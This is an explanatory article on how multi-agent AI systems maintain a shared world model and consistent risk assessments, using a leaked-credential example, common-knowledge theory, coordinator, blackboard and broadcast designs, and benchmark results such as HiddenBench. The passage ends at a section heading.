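# How multi-agent AI systems maintain a shared world model and consistent risk assessments

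## What it means for agents to share a picture of the world and its risks

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task or monitor an environment together. Companies use these systems to write software, search for information and run computer services. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation, so two agents can act on different facts or judge the same risk differently. A system's shared world model is the set of facts, estimates and open questions that all its agents should work from. To maintain it, designers have to get information from the agents that have it to the agents that need it without introducing errors. Consistent risk assessments require more than a shared world model, because agents with the same facts can still weigh them differently.

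### Agents and their contexts

An agent is a program that takes in information, decides and acts over several steps. Most current agents rest on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate more. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model receives a text describing the task and what has happened so far, and produces an instruction for a tool, such as a database query. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the text, which the model receives in the next turn.

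Engineers call that text the agent's context. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as private to the agent and append-only, meaning that new material is added at the end and old material stays unchanged. If an agent reads a setting as "on" and somebody then switches it off, the agent will keep treating it as "on" until it reads the setting again or receives a message about the change.

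Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, express the same dependence as a formula. At each step, agent *i* chooses its action as *a* = π*ᵢ*(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *Q* is the task, *m* is what the agent has retrieved from memory, and *o* is its current observation, including the part of the interaction history visible to it. The action depends only on these inputs, so a fact in another agent's history can affect this agent's action only if a message, a file or a memory entry carries it across.

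Designers often give agents separate contexts on purpose. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent starts several subagents, each of which explores one aspect of a question in its own context and sends back a condensed result. This lets the system work through more text than one model can hold. But Anthropic wrote in 2025 that multi-agent systems were poorly suited to work in which all agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another. The current documentation for its programming tool, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, still recommends a single session or subagents over a team for work with many dependencies. Members of a team have separate contexts and coordinate through a task list and a mailbox.

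### The leaked-credential example

Suppose four agents monitor a company's computer service and must judge whether a credential (a password or digital key) has leaked to an outsider.

- The login agent reads the login logs.
- The permissions agent reads the record of changes to who may do what.
- The advisory agent reads security warnings from outside the company, and also the shared store, the database that all four agents read from and write to.
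- The operations agent can cut off access.

Before today's evidence, the probability of a leak is 5%. The login agent then finds a strange login, which is 6 times as likely with a leak as without one. For example, if such a login appears on 1% of days without a leak, it appears on 6% of days with one. The probability of a leak given this login depends on both that ratio and the initial 5%. The permissions agent finds an odd permission change, which is 4 times as likely with a leak. Meanwhile, the advisory agent reads the login alert in the shared store and repeats it in its own warning as if it were new.

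The group investigates when the probability of a leak is above 50% and cuts off access when it is above 80%. In practice, these action thresholds depend on the downsides of each action and the harm a missed leak would do. All the figures are illustrative.

### Why access to the same files is not enough

Giving every agent access to the same shared store does not guarantee that they share a picture of the world, as a case recorded by Lyu and colleagues shows. They ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's software services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to check which version one of them, called geo, was running and create a matching trial copy.

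When agent A listed the services, the trial copy did not exist yet. At 4.5 seconds agent B read geo's version, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the trial copy on that version. At 8.2 seconds agent A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, and no alarm went off, but the cluster held a trial copy on a version known to be bad, due to serve real customers at the next release. Agent A's closing check listed the new copy, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident. If the two agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up on the good version.

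Both agents had access to the same cluster throughout, and Lyu and colleagues find no error in the reasoning of either. The agents held different versions of one fact, and neither had any sign that the versions differed. So to share a world model, agents need to be able to tell how old a claim is and where it came from, as well as have a common place to look things up.

Some systems record the source and age of each piece of information an agent holds. *MASBench* (2026) tests teams of LLM agents that each see part of a simulated world. Every agent with memory keeps its own map, and each entry lists a location, the resources there, the time of the information, its source and how stale it may be. An agent's own observations take priority over older facts from messages. Two agents' maps can still differ, but the labels show which entry is newer and which came from a message.

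*Belief-State Engine* (2026) raises a different objection to plain text as a world model. It argues that LLM agents lack a sufficient statistic of their history, which is a compact summary that keeps everything in past observations that bears on the next decision. It also claims that no amount of reasoning over a raw log can recover what the rules of probability would give automatically. That is a strong claim, and the paper presents it as a position on why agents fail. The narrower point is hard to dispute. A store that contains "strange login at 09:14" and "odd permission change at 09:20" includes no estimate of whether a credential has leaked, so four agents can read both lines and reach four different estimates.

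### Risk assessments and what makes them consistent

A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, in order to inform a decision. NIST, the US standards agency, names four elements of a classic assessment in information security: threats, vulnerabilities, impact and the likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) covers them. In the leaked-credential example, the threat is an outsider with a stolen key, the vulnerability is that the key still works, and the impact depends on what the key opens. Two agents that agree on the likelihood can still differ on the risk if one believes the key opens a test server and the other believes it opens the customer database.

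Risk assessments are consistent if, given the same evidence, they agree within a stated tolerance and lead to compatible actions. Before any agent has reported anything, the login agent should assign a higher probability to a leak than the operations agent does, because only the login agent has seen the strange login. Forcing their estimates to match at that stage would discard the login agent's information, so the login agent should report its evidence instead. If their estimates still differ by more than the tolerance after both have seen the same evidence, they are inconsistent.

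The condition about actions is needed because the gap between two agents' estimates doesn't determine whether they will act the same way. If one agent puts the probability of a leak at 60% and another at 75%, they differ by fifteen points but both investigate. If their estimates are 79% and 81%, they differ by only two points, but one leaves access open and the other cuts it off. A check that only required estimates to be within five points of each other would flag the first pair, which is harmless, and miss the second.

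Agents' risk assessments can be consistent and still be wrong. If all four agents treat the advisory agent's warning as independent evidence, each counts the login twice, and they all reach the same inflated probability. They can also agree on a wrong probability if the 5% they all start from is out of date. Stable agreement on something untrue is a false consensus, and a group that measures only agreement among its members will count it as a success.

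### Distributed, mutual and common knowledge

"The agents know about the login" can mean several things, and some joint actions require stronger forms of knowledge than others. The standard distinctions in computing come from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990). Under its main definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation in which the agent would have exactly the same information. This definition doesn't attribute mental states to machines. It also implies that an agent knows everything that follows from its information, whereas a language model can have two facts in its context and fail to combine them. Anything the theory shows to be impossible for such ideal reasoners is therefore also impossible for LLM agents.

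A group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. When the login agent has seen the login and the permissions agent the permission change, the group has distributed knowledge that both happened on the same day, though no single agent knows it. *Mutual knowledge* is stronger: every agent in the group knows the fact. *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With E(*p*) for "everyone knows *p*", common knowledge of *p* is the infinite conjunction

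E(*p*) and E(E(*p*)) and E(E(E(*p*))) and …

Knowing what others know can change what a group is able to do. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not their own. Their father keeps asking whether either can prove that he or she is muddy. Both already know that at least one child is muddy, but without help they will answer "no" every time. If the father first announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, they answer "no" once and "yes" the second time. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered "yes" at once. She can reason this way because she learned from the announcement that Bob knew at least one of them was muddy. If the father had instead told each child privately, they would have kept answering "no", because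 neither would have learned what the other knew.

LLM agents do not reliably recognize on their own that they share information. In a clue-giving game in *Beneath the Surface* (2026), two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both received a set of stories that other players did not have. When the experimenters did not tell the two models that they shared the stories, their reasoning traces showed little sign that either worked it out, even with a memory of the last three rounds. These were 2025 models playing a parlour game, so the result is a reason for caution but does not measure how current agents perform at work. It does suggest the simple precaution of telling agents who else has received a piece of information.

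Halpern and Moses observe that all these distinctions vanish when several processors share a common memory and their knowledge depends on its contents. Whatever the group knows in the distributed sense is then common knowledge as well. Although a shared store resembles this common memory, each LLM agent acts on its own context, which holds copies of whatever it read, as of the time it read them. The levels therefore separate again, and agents must communicate to move a fact up from one level to the next.

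### The two generals

How much shared knowledge agents can gain by communicating depends on the channel. In a well-known thought experiment, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but either division loses if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will.

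Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack until B confirms. B's confirmation also arrives, but B does not know that, and B knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore needs A to confirm the confirmation. Each delivered message adds one layer of "A knows that B knows", but the generals need infinitely many layers, so no finite number of messages is enough.

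No scheme can guarantee a joint attack if messages can be lost. Suppose some scheme did so after a certain number of deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the scheme guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the scheme works with one delivery fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, so the generals would have to attack together without ever communicating. This is impossible, because they had no plan to begin with.

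Halpern and Moses generalised the result from attacks to common knowledge. They showed that when messages may fail to arrive, the facts that are common knowledge at any given time are exactly those that would be common knowledge if no message had arrived, given the same starting point and clock readings. Messages over such a channel therefore create no common knowledge, even if they all arrive. Agents with a common clock can still have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they would have it without any messages.

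Reliable delivery is not enough to guarantee common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and doesn't record when it was sent. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it, and each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it. If the delay were always exactly one second, both would have common knowledge after one second, so the obstacle is uncertainty about timing. Practical systems always have some such uncertainty, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, they cannot gain common knowledge of anything new.

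### What designers aim for instead

Computer networks nevertheless coordinate, because most tasks don't need perfectly simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses define weaker states of knowledge that match what these tasks do need.

One form of shared knowledge holds within a time bound. If a channel delivers every message to all agents, with no more than two seconds between the earliest and latest arrival, then an agent that receives an alert knows that everyone will have it within two seconds, and that everyone who has it knows the same. This supports actions that must happen within two seconds of one another. Distributed databases have a similar gap, because different sites record a transaction at slightly different moments and can show inconsistent histories in between. If delivery is certain but may take any length of time, agents can still have eventual common knowledge, which is enough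 for actions that everyone takes sooner or later. A third form depends on clock readings. A message can state that it will have reached everyone by 12:00:05 on their own clocks, and each agent can then treat it as shared once its own clock shows that time. Protocols that work in numbered phases do much the same, using the phase number as the clock.

None of these solves the problem when a channel can lose messages permanently. Halpern and Moses prove that the two generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will *eventually* follow. The generals can still achieve a high probability of joint action, given suitable assumptions about how often messages are lost.

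Other papers change the concept instead of the goal. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a notion of common knowledge for changing environments where the traditional kind does not arise. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) uses common ground, a basis from which everyone involved can infer a finite part of the infinite chain.

It can also be safe for agents to act as if they had common knowledge. Halpern and Moses's condition is that nothing any agent will ever observe contradicts the assumption, though the assumption may still be false. The error is harmless if two machines assume they heard an announcement at the same moment when they heard it a few milliseconds apart, but it is dangerous if agents wrongly believe that no credential has leaked and none of them reads a log that could show otherwise.

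The four agents do not need common knowledge to cut off access, because the operations agent acts alone. The evidence starts out as distributed knowledge and has to reach that agent with a record of where it came from. Once access is off, the login agent must also be told promptly. Otherwise, it will see a burst of failed logins from the account's rightful owner and may report them as a new attack. A time bound on delivery is enough to prevent this, provided the message arrives.

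## Choosing a coordinator, a shared store or direct broadcast

In the leaked-credential example, the login agent has a fact that the operations agent needs. Designers can move that fact in three ways. Agents can report to a coordinator, a program that decides what the group's picture is and sends it back to them. They can write to and read from a shared store. Or each agent can broadcast its findings directly to all the others. The choice affects how many messages the group sends, how long a warning takes to arrive and what happens when one part fails. Designers can also use a single agent, which does better than any team on some tasks.

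### Reporting to a coordinator

Suppose the login agent reports the strange login to the coordinator. The coordinator compares the report with the others, revises the group's estimate and sends the result to the operations agent, which cuts off access if the estimate is above 80%. The observation reaches the operations agent through two messages in sequence, with the coordinator's work in between. If all four agents send a report and receive the result, the round takes eight messages. With *n* agents it takes 2*n*, so traffic grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

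Most of the delay comes from the coordinator's work, because programs can exchange messages very quickly. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, cite measurements of one multi-agent pipeline in which the communication protocol added about 7.2 milliseconds per handoff, or 0.11% of the running time. Running the models took almost all the rest. In their own tests on a laptop, fixed rules checked a message in well under a millisecond, while a small language model took 9.5 seconds on average. At that speed, a coordinator using the model to check one report at a time would need 38 seconds for four reports that arrived together. Faster hardware would reduce the wait, but every report would still have to go through the coordinator.

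Gosmar and Dahl propose a design in which a coordinator also keeps the rules for judging danger the same across a system. Sentinel Agents watch the messages that other agents exchange. They report incidents, such as attempts to slip hidden instructions to an agent, to a Coordinator Agent in a standard format. The Coordinator can then change the security policy, which includes detection rules and filtering thresholds, and send the new policy to all the Sentinels. For example, if the Sentinel beside the login agent reports a new kind of attack, the Sentinel beside the permissions agent can start to block it without having encountered it.

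Gosmar and Dahl did not test this loop. They measured only how well a Sentinel detects attacks, mainly on 1,000 synthetic messages, and they state that the evaluation does not validate the full architecture. It remains open whether policy updates would reach every Sentinel in time or make the agents' judgments more consistent.

A coordinator's main strength is that one program has all the reports, so it can detect that the advisory agent's warning repeats the login agent's alert and send every agent the same estimate. Its main weakness is that the group depends on it. If the coordinator stops, the login report never reaches the operations agent, and if it accepts a false claim, it passes that claim to every agent. It also has to shorten the reports it receives. If it forwards only "suspicious activity, medium risk", for example, the operations agent won't have the account name it needs to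 act.

### Writing to a shared store

With a shared store, the login agent writes one entry with the account, the time and the source log. The entry is the same whichever agents will use it, so the login agent's work doesn't change if the company adds a fifth agent. The store also keeps a history, which helps an agent that starts late.

The operations agent learns of the login when it next reads the store. If it reads every five minutes, the delay is two and a half minutes on average and five at most. A notification can shorten the delay, but then some program has to determine which agents to notify. Two agents may also write at the same time and overwrite each other's entries.

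#### The blackboard architecture

The blackboard architecture is an older way to decide which agent should read what, and when. Its best-known early example is Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Because speech is ambiguous and no single method could reliably turn sound into sentences, Hearsay-II combined many specialist programs, called knowledge sources. One proposed syllables from segments of sound, another proposed words from syllables, and others worked out which words could form a phrase. The knowledge sources communicated only through a shared database, the blackboard, which held competing hypotheses at several levels, from sounds up to phrases. Each hypothesis had a credibility rating.

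A control component decided which knowledge source ran next. Each knowledge source had a condition describing the entries it could work on, and it became a candidate when a new entry met that condition. A scheduler then ranked the candidates by how much each was likely to contribute. A confident guess at one word could thus lead the system to look for a word likely to appear next to it, even where the sound alone was unclear.

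In the leaked-credential example, the strange login would be a low-level entry, and "a credential has leaked" would be a higher-level hypothesis with a rating. The login would make the permissions agent a candidate to run, and the control component would run it to look for changes to the same account. If the permissions agent found one, the rating would rise, and the control component would run the operations agent. Each agent on this path needs one read and one write, and the control component must make a decision before each one runs.

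tianpan.co's *The Blackboard Is Back* (2026) argues that agent teams working on a shared document have rebuilt the blackboard, but that very few have rebuilt the credibility ratings, the levels or the scheduler. This is a blogger's judgment and not a survey, but the missing parts do matter for risk. Without ratings, an agent that reads "credential leaked" cannot tell a guess from a confirmed finding.

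#### A blackboard of language models

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a blackboard system from language models, which they call LbMAS. Given a question, a model first invents several experts in related fields. They join five standing agents:

- A planner breaks the question into smaller tasks.
- A critic points out errors.
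- A conflict-resolver finds contradictions and asks the agents involved to discuss them in a private space.
- A cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages.
- A decider judges whether the board holds enough for an answer.

In each round, a control unit, also a language model, chooses which agents act based on the question, the contents of the board and the descriptions of the experts. Each chosen agent receives the whole board as its prompt and adds its output to the board. The agents have no memories of their own and no other way to communicate. If the decider has given no answer after four rounds, every agent proposes one, and the system picks the answer most similar to the rest.

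LbMAS averaged 81.7% on six sets of test questions, slightly ahead of ChatEval (80.6%), the best of the three fixed-structure multi-agent systems compared, and a single Qwen model that reasoned step by step (80.1%). On the MATH benchmark, the single model scored higher, with 76.4% to LbMAS's 72.8%. LbMAS randomly assigned each agent a Qwen or Llama model, and Llama was weaker at mathematics. When all the agents ran on Qwen, LbMAS scored 78.6%.

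Han and Zhang also removed the control unit and let the agents decide for themselves whether to respond. Accuracy changed by about half a percentage point or less on three test sets, but the system used far more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Token use rose from 4.7 million to 13.9 million on MATH and from 5.1 million to 18.8 million on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the cleaner only marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, accuracy fell slightly, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

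These results provide little evidence about how well a blackboard pools information held by different agents, because every agent could read the whole question from the start and none had a private log. Han and Zhang did not compare a shared board with separate agent memories, but they call for experiments that do.

*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts evidence that is easier to check on a blackboard. The system writes programs for programming contests, and its board holds the problem's constraints, possible strategies, test cases that break a draft, and repair notes. It uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of a control unit that reads the board and picks an agent. The search tries different sequences of steps, scores the results and spends more effort on the branches that score well. When a draft fails a test, the system writes the failure to the board, so an attempt on another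 branch can avoid the same mistake. For each of two 2025 contests, ARIADNE solved 7 of 13 problems within five attempts, and the best rival system solved 5. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much the board contributed to the gain.

#### Typed entries in place of text

Hearsay-II's entries had a fixed structure, while most current agents exchange free text. The 2026 proposal *Beyond Text-Passing* would replace text messages with a shared world model made of typed state, in which each entry has a declared kind, such as a time or an account status. The state must also satisfy invariants, which are rules that must always hold. One invariant might be that an account cannot be both active and cut off. Software could reject an entry that broke this rule before another agent acted on it.

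The proposal adds a shared graph of causes, which would let agents trace what led to a given state, and a common budget for deciding which agents get computing resources. It argues that passing text limits consistency, efficiency and auditability in ways that better-engineered messages cannot fix. But the paper presents the design as a blueprint, so that claim still needs a test against a well-built text system.

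*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) removes direct messages. Each role can read only a declared slice of the store, and the formal definition of an agent has no input for messages from other agents. The login agent can therefore influence the operations agent only through the store, where an auditor can look for that influence. The definition of an agent covers ordinary programs, language models and a person typing decisions at a terminal. In *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026), agents likewise receive snapshots of a common model of their domain and work on it through authorised operations.

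A drawback of typed entries is that designers must define the types in advance. If the login agent detects something odd that fits none of them, the observation may never reach the store. A free-text field for unclassified observations reduces this risk, though software can't check it as strictly as typed entries.

### Broadcasting to everyone

With direct broadcast, the login agent sends its report to the other three agents. The operations agent receives it in one message, without waiting for a coordinator or for its next check of a shared store. There is also no central hub whose failure would stop all communication. But if all four agents report, they send twelve messages. For *n* agents the total is *n*(*n* − 1), so ten agents send 90 messages, compared with 20 through a coordinator. Each agent also needs a rule for deciding when a finding is worth sending.

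Every message takes up room in the receiver's context. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, argues that when a system resends all its shared material at every step, token use grows with the product of the number of agents, the number of steps and the size of the material. If four agents each receive a 5,000-token incident file at each of 20 steps, they take in 400,000 tokens, even if only one line has changed. Sending only the changes avoids most of this token use, but an agent that misses a message then lacks that information and may not notice.

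Designers can also cut traffic by connecting each agent to only a few others. In *AgentsNet* (2025), networked language-model agents exchange messages only with their immediate neighbours, and every agent must give its answer after a fixed number of rounds. A fact moves at most one link per round, so an observation that starts four links away from the operations agent needs at least four rounds to arrive. Any agent on the way may reword it or leave it out.

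Peers can exchange arguments as well as observations. In a debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and respond over several rounds. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (2026), a blog post reviewing research in the field, reports that one debate method scaled poorly beyond two debaters because the arguments filled the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

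A deeper problem for risk assessment is that no program holds a world model for the whole group. Each agent builds its own from the messages it has received. When the advisory agent broadcasts its repeat of the login alert, each of the three agents that receive it has to recognise it as a repeat. If two do and one doesn't, their estimates will differ even though they received the same messages.

#### The global workspace

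A global workspace also uses broadcast but limits how many messages are sent at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the idea in the 1980s as a theory of human consciousness, drawing partly on blackboard systems such as Hearsay-II. In AI designs, the participants are usually subsystems of one program, such as modules for vision, memory and planning. Each subsystem submits a message with a score for its importance. The messages compete for a channel that can hold only a few, every subsystem receives the winners, and the cycle repeats.

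If the four agents in the leaked-credential example worked this way, the strange login might win one cycle and the odd permission change the next. All four would then have the same two facts in the same order, and their contexts would fill slowly. An observation would reach the operations agent in one broadcast, but only after winning a cycle. The design could fail if the permission change, which is weak evidence by itself but very important in combination with the login, kept losing to more dramatic alerts unrelated to a leak. Designers could counter this by raising the score of an item that has waited a long time or that concerns the same account as a recent winner.

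#### Mixing the designs

A system can use different designs for different jobs. *CoAct* has no coordinator, but its agents share a compact memory and synchronise before any action that changes a shared or outside environment. They can use other tools independently. Under this rule, the four agents could each read logs on their own but would have to synchronise before any of them cut off access.

In a 2026 paper, Pavel Shuvalov and co-authors argue more generally that coordination should be a layer that designers can configure separately from the agents' reasoning and access to information. A company could then keep the same shared store while trying a coordinator, peer decisions or a scheduler.

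### A comparison with equal computing budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared several of these designs under controlled conditions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work.

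The five architectures were a single agent and four kinds of team. In the independent team, agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In the centralised team, agents communicated only with an orchestrator, which is a coordinator that also assigns tasks. In the decentralised team, all agents exchanged messages in rounds of debate. The hybrid team had an orchestrator but also allowed some messages between agents. Every architecture had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. The members of a team therefore had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

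Kim and colleagues left out blackboards, on the grounds that classical ones assume structured messages rather than natural language. Their study therefore helps in choosing between a coordinator and direct messages, but it did not test a shared store.

| Architecture | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
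| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, teams that communicated took three and a half to six times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded about as often. Results varied very widely between tasks. On financial analysis, the centralised team raised success from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Minecraft crafting, success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 17.0% with independent agents, a relative drop of 70.0%, and every other kind of team did at least 39% worse than the single agent.

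The execution records suggest that the results depended on whether the work could be usefully divided. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Direct messages between peers gave the best results on web research and office tasks, but improved on a single agent by only 9.2% and 5.6% respectively.

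Kim and colleagues measured how often an agent failed to use a fact that the system had already established. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% in their baseline, 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Both kinds of communication apparently helped agents keep track of shared facts. But too many channels increased the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, from 1.8% with an orchestrator alone to 12.4% in the hybrid team.

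#### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. They define error amplification as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures, and they estimate it from the tokens in execution records. A team can waste many steps on a mistake and still deliver the right result, so the first figure does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

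The paper's task-level measure divides the team's final failure rate by the single agent's, giving a reported ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table above give similar or smaller values. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For central coordination the ratio is 1.01, so on average it barely changed the failure rate.

The task-level figure is more useful for most design decisions because it counts the failures that users see. The larger figures also call for caution because the study applies a single trace-level value per architecture to all six benchmarks, and the measure had no significant effect on success by itself in the statistical analysis. The value for independent agents is hard to interpret, since the definition refers to failures of coordination between agents, but the paper counts no such failures for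 agents that never communicate.

#### How far the results predict

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, so it explained only about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held back from the fitting. A simpler formula with only capability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the other variables added little. The full formula was better at ranking architectures, and identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was much less accurate at predicting success rates on a benchmark not used in the fitting.

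Adding agents tended to bring little or no gain once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. Of the study's results, this one held up best under the statistical checks. Kim and colleagues also project, from the measured growth in turns, that a team of ten would take about 157 turns. They conclude that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each one too little to reason with. A company that can increase the budget as it adds agents may not reach that limit so soon.

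All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger single agents will pass the 45% mark on more tasks. The benchmarks also measure task completion, not how consistent the agents' risk assessments are.

### Matching the design to the task

A designer can first ask whether one agent could read everything relevant and do the work alone, since there would then be no separate world models to keep consistent. In the leaked-credential example, a single agent might manage on a quiet day, but the logs may be too large for one context, and the company may not want the agent that reads outside warnings to be able to cut off access.

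Combining all three designs seems sensible for the four agents. They can write evidence to a shared store, a coordinator can turn it into one estimate, and the operations agent can broadcast that access is off. The table gives a starting point for other tasks. Its advice on single agents, coordinators and peer messages draws on the comparison by Kim and colleagues, while its advice on stores, urgent warnings and global workspaces is based more on how the designs work than on direct comparisons.

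| Feature of the task | Design to try first | Why | What to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step depends closely on the one before | Single agent | Every team did at least 39% worse on Minecraft crafting | A context too small for the task |
| A single agent already succeeds on about half the tasks | Single agent | Extra agents have little room to improve the result | Mistakes that no second agent checks |
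| Evidence divides into separate parts and leads to one decision | Coordinator | One program can compare all the reports and issue one estimate | Failure of the coordinator, queues and lost detail |
| Many agents need the same facts over a long period | Shared store | One entry serves every reader, including late arrivals | Old readings and simultaneous writes |
| Nobody can plan the order of work in advance | Blackboard with a control component | New entries determine which agent runs next | High token use if every agent responds to everything |
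| A few agents search a wide area in parallel | Direct messages between peers | Agents can redirect one another without waiting for a hub | Traffic that grows with the square of the group's size |
| A warning must arrive within seconds | Broadcast, with a copy in the shared store | The warning takes one message and waits in no queue | Repeated warnings that look like new evidence |
| Many subsystems of one AI need a common focus | Global workspace | All of them receive the same few items | Weak signals that never win the competition |
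| An action is hard to undo | Any of the team designs, with a joint check before the action | Agents can work separately until the moment that matters | Delay while the agents synchronise |

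## Getting each agent to report what it alone knows

A coordinator, a shared store or a broadcast channel can pass on a finding only after an agent has reported it. In the leaked-credential example, the group investigates when the probability of a leak rises above 50%. The strange login and the odd permission change are enough to raise it that far only when combined, and only if they are separate pieces of evidence. If the permissions agent treats its finding as minor and doesn't report it, nobody investigates, whichever design the company has chosen. In experiments, groups of language-model agents often leave out facts of this kind, though fairly simple changes to how they exchange information correct much of the problem.

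### The hidden-profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden-profile tasks in 1985 to study how human groups pool information. All members of a group receive some shared facts that favour a wrong choice, and each member also receives a private fact. The right choice becomes clear only when the group combines the private facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of such tasks for language-model agents. In one task, four agents lead a village that must evacuate to one of three places. All four receive the same seven facts, and each also receives one fact that the others don't.

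| Destination | Shared facts | Private facts |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there. Hotels are ready with supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the truck. |
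| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. The school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | None |

North Hill is the right choice because its driveway is still open, although it looks worst on the shared facts. The river and the dam together mean that the bridge will soon be under water, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. No single private fact is enough to show this, and agent 1's fact may even sound reassuring. The agents also don't know that their information differs, so agent 1 has no sign that the others lack the fact about the river.

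People find these tasks hard too. Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people. When the information was divided among the participants, 12.5% of them chose correctly before a 15-minute chat and 38.5% afterwards. Among people who had all the facts from the start, 60.4% chose correctly. Agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, improved from 0.8% to 23.3% through discussion when the information was divided, and scored 73.3% when they had all the facts.

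### What HiddenBench found

The full benchmark has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. Groups that fail such a task after discussion have usually failed to pool the facts, because a single agent with all the facts can usually solve it.

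Across 15 models, groups with information divided among the agents reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with complete information reached 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, but scored 98.1% alone with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that were better at solving the tasks alone weren't reliably better in groups.

Li and colleagues then tried several obvious remedies, mostly with GPT-4.1 on three tasks:

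- **More rounds.** Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then fell to 13.3% after twenty. The margins of error are wide, so the fall may be chance, but longer discussion clearly didn't close the gap.
- **More agents.** Groups of three reached 51.4% and groups of seven 2.3%. The decline was uneven, and the larger groups had different tasks, only five for each size.
- **Prompts to share.** Telling agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Asking them to be cooperative or to reason step by step made little difference.
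- **Appointed dissenters.** One adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%.

The result for dissenters suggests that a remedy that helps one model may hinder another. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already bringing out the facts on these three tasks, and an agent assigned to object hindered the discussion.

#### Separating reporting from reasoning

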